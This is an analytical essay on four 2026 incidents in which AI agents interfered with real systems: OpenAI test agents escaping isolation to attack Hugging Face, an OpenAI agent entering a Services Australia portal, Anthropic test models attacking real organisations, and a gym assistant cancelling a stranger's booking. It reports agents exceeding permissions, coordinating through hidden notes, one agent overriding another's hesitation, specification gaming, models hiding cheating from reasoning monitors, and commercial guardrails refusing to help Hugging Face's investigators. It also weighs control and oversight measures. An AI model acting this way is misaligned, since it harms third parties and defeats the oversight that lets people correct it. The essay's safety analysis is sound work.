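Between July and September 2026, the public learned of four incidents in which an AI agent interfered with other people's systems without permission. One was the Medicare break-in that led to the planned regulator. One of the others involved a person who wanted a place in a gym class, and the remaining three incidents, including the Medicare break-in, happened while a company was training or testing its own models.

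### Four incidents in 2026

OpenAI tested how well several models could break into software by having agents work through ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, on isolated virtual machines with no direct internet access. In July some of the agents escaped, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model that the company never meant to release.

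The agents were supposed to work separately, but they left each other notes in a service meant for installing software. Of the exercises they discussed in these notes, 93 per cent were among the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. OpenAI (2026) first described the agents as intent on finding the solutions. Its later investigation found that most agents already had the answer. They carried on because they had read that the marking software also checked how an agent got it. OpenAI's version of that software made no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face didn't improve their scores.

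The Medicare break-in happened earlier but took longer to come to light. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into a statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for the access and for how the company had handled its response. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* for the rapid review described the cause as misaligned activity by a non-public model.

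Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, checked its own tests after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open. The three models reacted differently:

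- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but didn't stop for that reason in any of them. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had noted early on that this would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.
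- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, worked out that the target was real and stopped.

In the gym incident that Zhu described in August, the assistant cancelled a stranger's reservation and booked classes further ahead than the gym meant to allow.

In each case, at least one step of a process like Data61's could have caught the problem:

| Incident | Question to ask beforehand | Control that could have stopped it | When somebody at the company noticed |
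|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | What will an agent do if it can't solve an exercise? | Monitoring, and an accepted way to give up | Early signs in late May, the full attack from 19 July |
| Medicare portal | What will it do if the data isn't public? | A rule that ends the task when a site refuses access | By 12 August, about eight weeks later |
| Anthropic's tests | What if the agent can reach real systems? | A check of the isolation before the first run | 24 July, for incidents going back to April |
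| Gym booking | Who else could lose out? | The user's approval before any cancellation | Only after the stranger had lost the place |

These are ordinary controls, and OpenAI and Anthropic already used similar ones on their public products. They had left them off to measure what the models could do without them. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often models on ExploitGym would compromise infrastructure if they ran with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring with hindsight. Still, the incidents are better evidence that the companies left controls out than that the controls don't work.

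It is harder to know whether the steps would be enough if a company applied all of them to a more capable system. They depend on people being able to list the hazards in advance and judge what the system did, on tests predicting how it behaves in use, and on safeguards failing independently.

### Listing hazards in advance

The questions in the table were easy to write after the events, but they are hard to write beforehand because there are so many possible routes. If the gym assistant has 20 kinds of action available and uses five steps to finish a job, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible sequences. An agent with 40 kinds of action and ten steps has 40¹⁰, or about 10 quadrillion. Nearly all of these are useless, but a more capable agent is better at finding the few that work, including some that nobody thought of.

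A list of possible harms is much shorter than a list of the ways an AI system could cause them. In his 2026 speech *AI Safety Forum*, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, described two cases that came before the Hugging Face attack. In 2016, an AI system that OpenAI had trained on a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points and never finished the race. In 2025, a model that was losing to a strong chess program altered the files that stored the positions of the pieces, and the program resigned. Zhu calls such behaviour specification gaming, which means achieving the measurable objective while defeating the purpose of the task. The Hugging Face attack was also specification gaming, so assessors had a decade of warning about this type of behaviour.

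OpenAI had foreseen that an agent might try to reach the internet and had isolated the agents' computers for that reason, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in another company's software. The cooperation between agents was probably harder to foresee. OpenAI believes that it grew out of training agents to work together on the same task, and that they then did so where they had no permission.

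Zhu accepts that people can't predict every route a capable agent might find, and adds that even a clear rule depends on understanding when it applies. The proposed answer is to inspect the agent's plan. Someone who sees that an assistant plans to cancel a stranger's booking can object without having predicted it. This is a good answer, since recognising a bad step is much easier than imagining every possible one.

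However, reviewing an agent's plan works only if the plan states the harmful step before the agent takes it. The OpenAI agents began with a plan to solve an exercise and drifted away from it over several days, as one of them noted in its written reasoning. Mythos 5 could have submitted an accurate plan to publish software in what it took to be a simulated library, and a reviewer who also thought the library was simulated would have approved it. A person or software therefore has to check both the plan and the facts of the situation again before each action that affects the outside world.

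### Whether tests predict use

People who worry about capable models often expect them to behave well in tests and worse afterwards. In Anthropic's tests, the models did harm partly because they thought they were in a test. So neither good nor harmful behaviour in a test shows how a model would act if it knew the situation was real.

Rare failures add to the difficulty. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and by the zero-failure calculation used for the tax assistant, a team would need about 70,000 runs without a failure to rule out a rate that high. Even a small rate can produce many failures when a company runs agents billions of times.

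The amount of reasoning a test allows also matters. OpenAI found that some agents pursued riskier strategies as they put more reasoning into a task, and that the agents mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack had used an extremely large amount of reasoning. In the international exercise that Seah and colleagues described, doubling the token limit hardly raised the number of puzzles the agents solved, so a tester might reasonably choose a lower limit to save money. But a limit high enough to measure success may be too low to show what an agent does after days of failure.

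OpenAI's hundredfold difference similarly implies that the bare model's behaviour is a poor guide to the finished product's, and that a product's good record is a poor guide to how the same model will behave when researchers run it without safeguards. An expert on Scimex, a site that publishes experts' reactions to the news, argued that changing an agent's tools, access, time or safeguards may greatly change its behaviour, and that no single benchmark score can capture this.

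Testing itself has also caused harm. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had clearly explained which systems were part of the exercise. The UK AI Security Institute's experience casts some doubt on this. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in one of its own tests, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there. In November, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* cautioned organisations against relying only on instructions or a model's built-in safeguards. It advised them to work out how an agent could misuse its access, limit the agent's permissions and practise emergency shutdowns.

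In 2024, Data61 researchers urged companies to test the whole system, keep testing it in use and turn each failure into a new test. This approach deals well with the difference between a model and a product. It is less suited to rare and serious failures, because companies learn from a failure only after it has happened. That is acceptable for an error such as an outdated tax rate. Prime Minister Albanese said the direct consequences of the Medicare break-in were minor but that such an incident could be more serious in other areas, according to Information Age.

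### Safeguards that fail together

Layers of protection add little when they share a weakness, as with the building firm's payment checks. In the 2026 incidents, the shared weakness was often a human decision. OpenAI's public products have four layers: special instructions, a model that reviews risky actions, software that classifies requests, and monitoring of the model's reasoning. OpenAI removed all four from its tests to measure the models' full abilities. Anthropic made a similar choice, so the safety of its tests depended on the isolation of the test environment, which both Anthropic and Irregular were wrong about.

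More capable agents add a second shared weakness, because they can pass on what they find. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of finding a way out of its isolated computer. If they work alone, about five get out. If any agent that succeeds can tell the others, the chance that all 1,000 learn of a way out is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

or more than 99 per cent, although the safeguard stops 99.5 per cent of the agents when they act separately. The calculation assumes that the same route works for everyone, which was roughly what happened at OpenAI. After one agent had found a way to reach the internet, the notes helped others to do the same.

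The agents also did not reliably check each other. One paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Their refusals show that a model's training can act as a safeguard when nothing else does, but a company could not rely on it.

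The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* similarly found that safeguards in general remain fragile. More than 100 experts wrote it, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Charlton noted its finding that advanced models show early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of their situation. Zhu was Australia's representative on its expert advisory panel, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). The report summarises evidence and doesn't recommend policies, so it supports Zhu's diagnosis more directly than it supports any particular remedy.

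Zhu's remedy is to use safeguards of different kinds, so that a trick that gets past a language model won't also get past a software rule or a person. The incidents suggest also checking who can turn the safeguards off. A company that claims six layers of safeguards could check how many would remain after one manager's decision, one wrong setting or one stolen password. For OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests, that number was close to one.

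Safeguards can also hinder defenders. Zhu recounts that Hugging Face tried to use leading AI models to analyse the attack, but their guardrails blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used open-source models that it ran itself.

### Judging what the system did

Even if every layer keeps good records, someone has to understand them. One person reading Anthropic's 141,006 transcripts at five minutes each would need about 11,750 hours, or roughly seven working years. Anthropic made the review possible by using AI agents to search the transcripts, and found three incidents within two days. But the search missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, only later, when it was assembling records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

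OpenAI's review of past runs found the Medicare break-in by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company told Services Australia 29 days later, by emailing an address for public tip-offs. Staff there saw the message the next day and took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability.

People can also see the evidence without recognising what it means. OpenAI staff noticed the agents' notes and some forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled an outage in early July did not know about the notes, so they fixed the fault they could see and let the tests resume. A clear rule about whom to tell would probably have helped more than better detection, and OpenAI has since written one.

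The monitoring that OpenAI credits with giving more than a day's warning reads the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. A subtler problem is that a model can learn to hide its intentions from this monitoring. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure of this kind, the model learned to hide its intention and continued to cheat, so anyone reading its reasoning would have thought it had become more honest.

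Baker and colleagues recommended against putting strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning. But developers could create the same pressure unintentionally, for example by choosing the model version that triggers the fewest alerts. A more capable model might also need to write down less of its reasoning.

Data61 can reply that its approach never depended on a model's reasoning alone. The list by Dong and colleagues also covers each tool an agent calls, with its inputs and results. If separate software writes the log, a model can't leave a payment out of it, even though it can leave a shortcut out of its reasoning. This only works if the agent can't reach the log, and the OpenAI agents eventually gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

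Speed also matters, because the agents went from one Hugging Face server to wide control of several groups of servers in about a day, before most investigations would have begun. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule is sensible because nobody has to understand an agent's actions before stopping it. It wastes some runs, but that is less serious for a laboratory than for, say, a hospital that relies on an agent to schedule operations.

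### Combining supervisors, rules and people

In his August article for CSIRO, Zhu argues that alignment depends on context and authority. The same action can be right in an exercise and criminal on a real network, and a model may not be able to distinguish the two. This raises the question of how much judgement developers should build into a model and how much a separate system should provide. Zhu doesn't think any one AI system has to be completely trustworthy. CSIRO envisages combining AI supervisors, software rules, cybersecurity controls, human strengths, monitoring, reversible actions and human approval for critical steps.

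For the gym assistant, an AI supervisor could read the plan and flag the cancellation, a software rule could stop the assistant from changing anyone else's booking, and the user would have to approve any cancellation. If all three failed, the gym could still restore the reservation before the class began. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) similarly recommended in July approval points for higher-risk activities, visibility over what agents do and the ability to reverse their actions.

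The main strength of this position is that organisations can act on it now. Even those that buy their models can change permissions and approvals. Potential victims can act too. Hugging Face and Services Australia had no say in how OpenAI trained its agents, but they could fix flaws in their own systems. The gym's software could have enforced the limits it showed to customers.

Reversibility is the weakest part. Designers often let an agent read freely and require approval only when it changes something. In the Medicare break-in and parts of the Hugging Face attack, the harm came mainly from reading, which can't be undone once the agent's owner has seen the data. According to ABC News, the information taken from the Medicare portal has since become public. By Zhu's standard, then, opening non-public data should count as a critical step that needs approval.

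Zhu also wants organisations and countries to be able to govern these supervisory systems themselves instead of relying on an overseas provider. Hugging Face's experience supports this, since commercial models refused to help when it most needed them. But a supervisor has to be capable enough to understand the agent's plan, so countries without their own leading models may have to choose between a weaker supervisor that they control and a stronger one run by an overseas provider.

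Zhu's article is an argument and doesn't include a trial. There is good evidence for some parts, such as the software rules that Hong and colleagues tested, but there is no evidence yet on how often the full combination would stop an agent as persistent as OpenAI's.

### A supervisor with no goals of its own

Bengio proposes a supervisory system called Scientist AI. As Zhu describes it, the system would be powerful but have no aims of its own. It would serve as a guardrail for agents that do have aims by estimating, before an agent acted, which claims were likely to be true and what the action could lead to.

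The incidents give this idea considerable support. Zhu points out that the OpenAI agents gained access and resources to solve exercises, not because they wanted power for its own sake. Almost any difficult task can produce such intermediate aims, which are called instrumental goals. A supervisor that only answers questions about consequences has no task to finish, so it has less reason to gain access or side with the agent it is checking. The go-ahead that persuaded the hesitant OpenAI agent came from another agent that had its own exercises to solve.

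Estimating probabilities would also have helped in Anthropic's tests. Mythos 5 judged correctly that publishing the software would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then treated the simulation as certain. A supervisor that was 95 per cent sure of the simulation would still have estimated a 5 per cent chance that the attack was real. A rule to block any action with more than a 1 per cent chance of serious harm would then have blocked publication.

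A strict rule produces false alarms, though. Suppose agents propose 10,000 actions, of which ten are harmful. The supervisor catches nine of the ten, perhaps missing the best disguised, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones, or about 100. People then receive about 109 warnings, of which nine are real. Reviewing 109 actions is far easier than reviewing 10,000, but reviewers may stop reading the warnings carefully when eleven in twelve are mistaken.

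Zhu notes that the supervisor itself can still be wrong. If its information comes from the same people who mistakenly believed that the test was isolated, it may be confidently wrong. It would probably have to be about as capable as the agents it watches, which makes it expensive. Someone could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer. Bengio's proposal depends on training a system of that ability that has no goals, and whether developers can do this is still an open question.

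### Aligning the model or slowing down

On a more pessimistic view, no surrounding process will be enough unless the model itself is aligned or its developers slow down. People who hold this view can accept that Data61's steps are useful for current systems. They argue that as agents become more capable, they will search these human-built steps more thoroughly for holes, while the people who run the process won't become correspondingly better at closing them. At some point, only the model's own inclinations will be left to prevent harm.

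Anthropic's tests are a small example. The usual safeguards were off and the isolation had failed, so only the models' own judgement could have prevented an attack. Opus 4.7 continued, Mythos 5 had doubts but dismissed them, and the newest model stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic acknowledges that these incidents were not a controlled comparison, and regards them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That judgement seems too lenient for Opus 4.7, which had recognised that the target was real.

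OpenAI's response combines both approaches. It is improving its security and monitoring, and training models to report that a task is impossible, distrust unauthorised instructions and keep to their original permissions during long tasks. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. As of late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The pause is a limited slowdown, and OpenAI accepts that it may have to hold back capabilities when its safeguards fall behind.

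Supporters of the process approach have two good replies. First, developers judge whether a model is aligned mostly by testing it, so a claim of alignment depends on tests predicting how the model behaves in use, just as Data61's approach does. The experiment by Baker and colleagues shows that training can make a model look better than it behaves. Second, slowing down affects only the developers who do it. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, and a hospital or a government portal will need protection from those whatever OpenAI decides.

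Both replies show that surrounding controls are necessary, but not that they will be sufficient. The disagreement is mainly about whether agents will become able to defeat all the controls at once before anyone notices, and whether the resulting harm could be reversed. The 2026 agents escaped one company's isolation, broke into another company and went undetected by OpenAI's security team for days, but they left a great deal of evidence and people shut them down. An agent that hid its activity would be a much harder test. No published trial has yet tested Data61's methods against such an agent, so the case for slowing down is strongest there.

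### The alignment project

CSIRO is leading a project on part of this problem, with support from the Australian AI Safety Institute and partners in the UK. According to Charlton, it explores how people can oversee and verify capable AI systems at scale. Charlton said Australia needs its own ability to understand what these systems can do, how they behave in unfamiliar situations and how to test whether they remain aligned with human goals. The government expected results before the end of 2026.

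The project is most relevant to whether people can judge what a system did, and the other safeguards often depend on this. An AI supervisor refers doubtful cases to a person, and human approval does little good if the person can't tell a good plan from a bad one.

In one useful experiment, researchers would give reviewers 200 plans, 20 of them containing a planted harmful step, some stated plainly and some disguised. Some reviewers would work alone, some with help from an AI supervisor, and the supervisor would also work by itself. The researchers could then repeat the test with plans from more capable agents. If the reviewers caught 18 harmful plans from a weaker agent and nine from a stronger one, human approval would become less reliable just as organisations came to depend on it more. Asking the reviewers how sure they were would also help, because a reviewer who knows that a plan is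 too complicated to judge can refuse to approve it.
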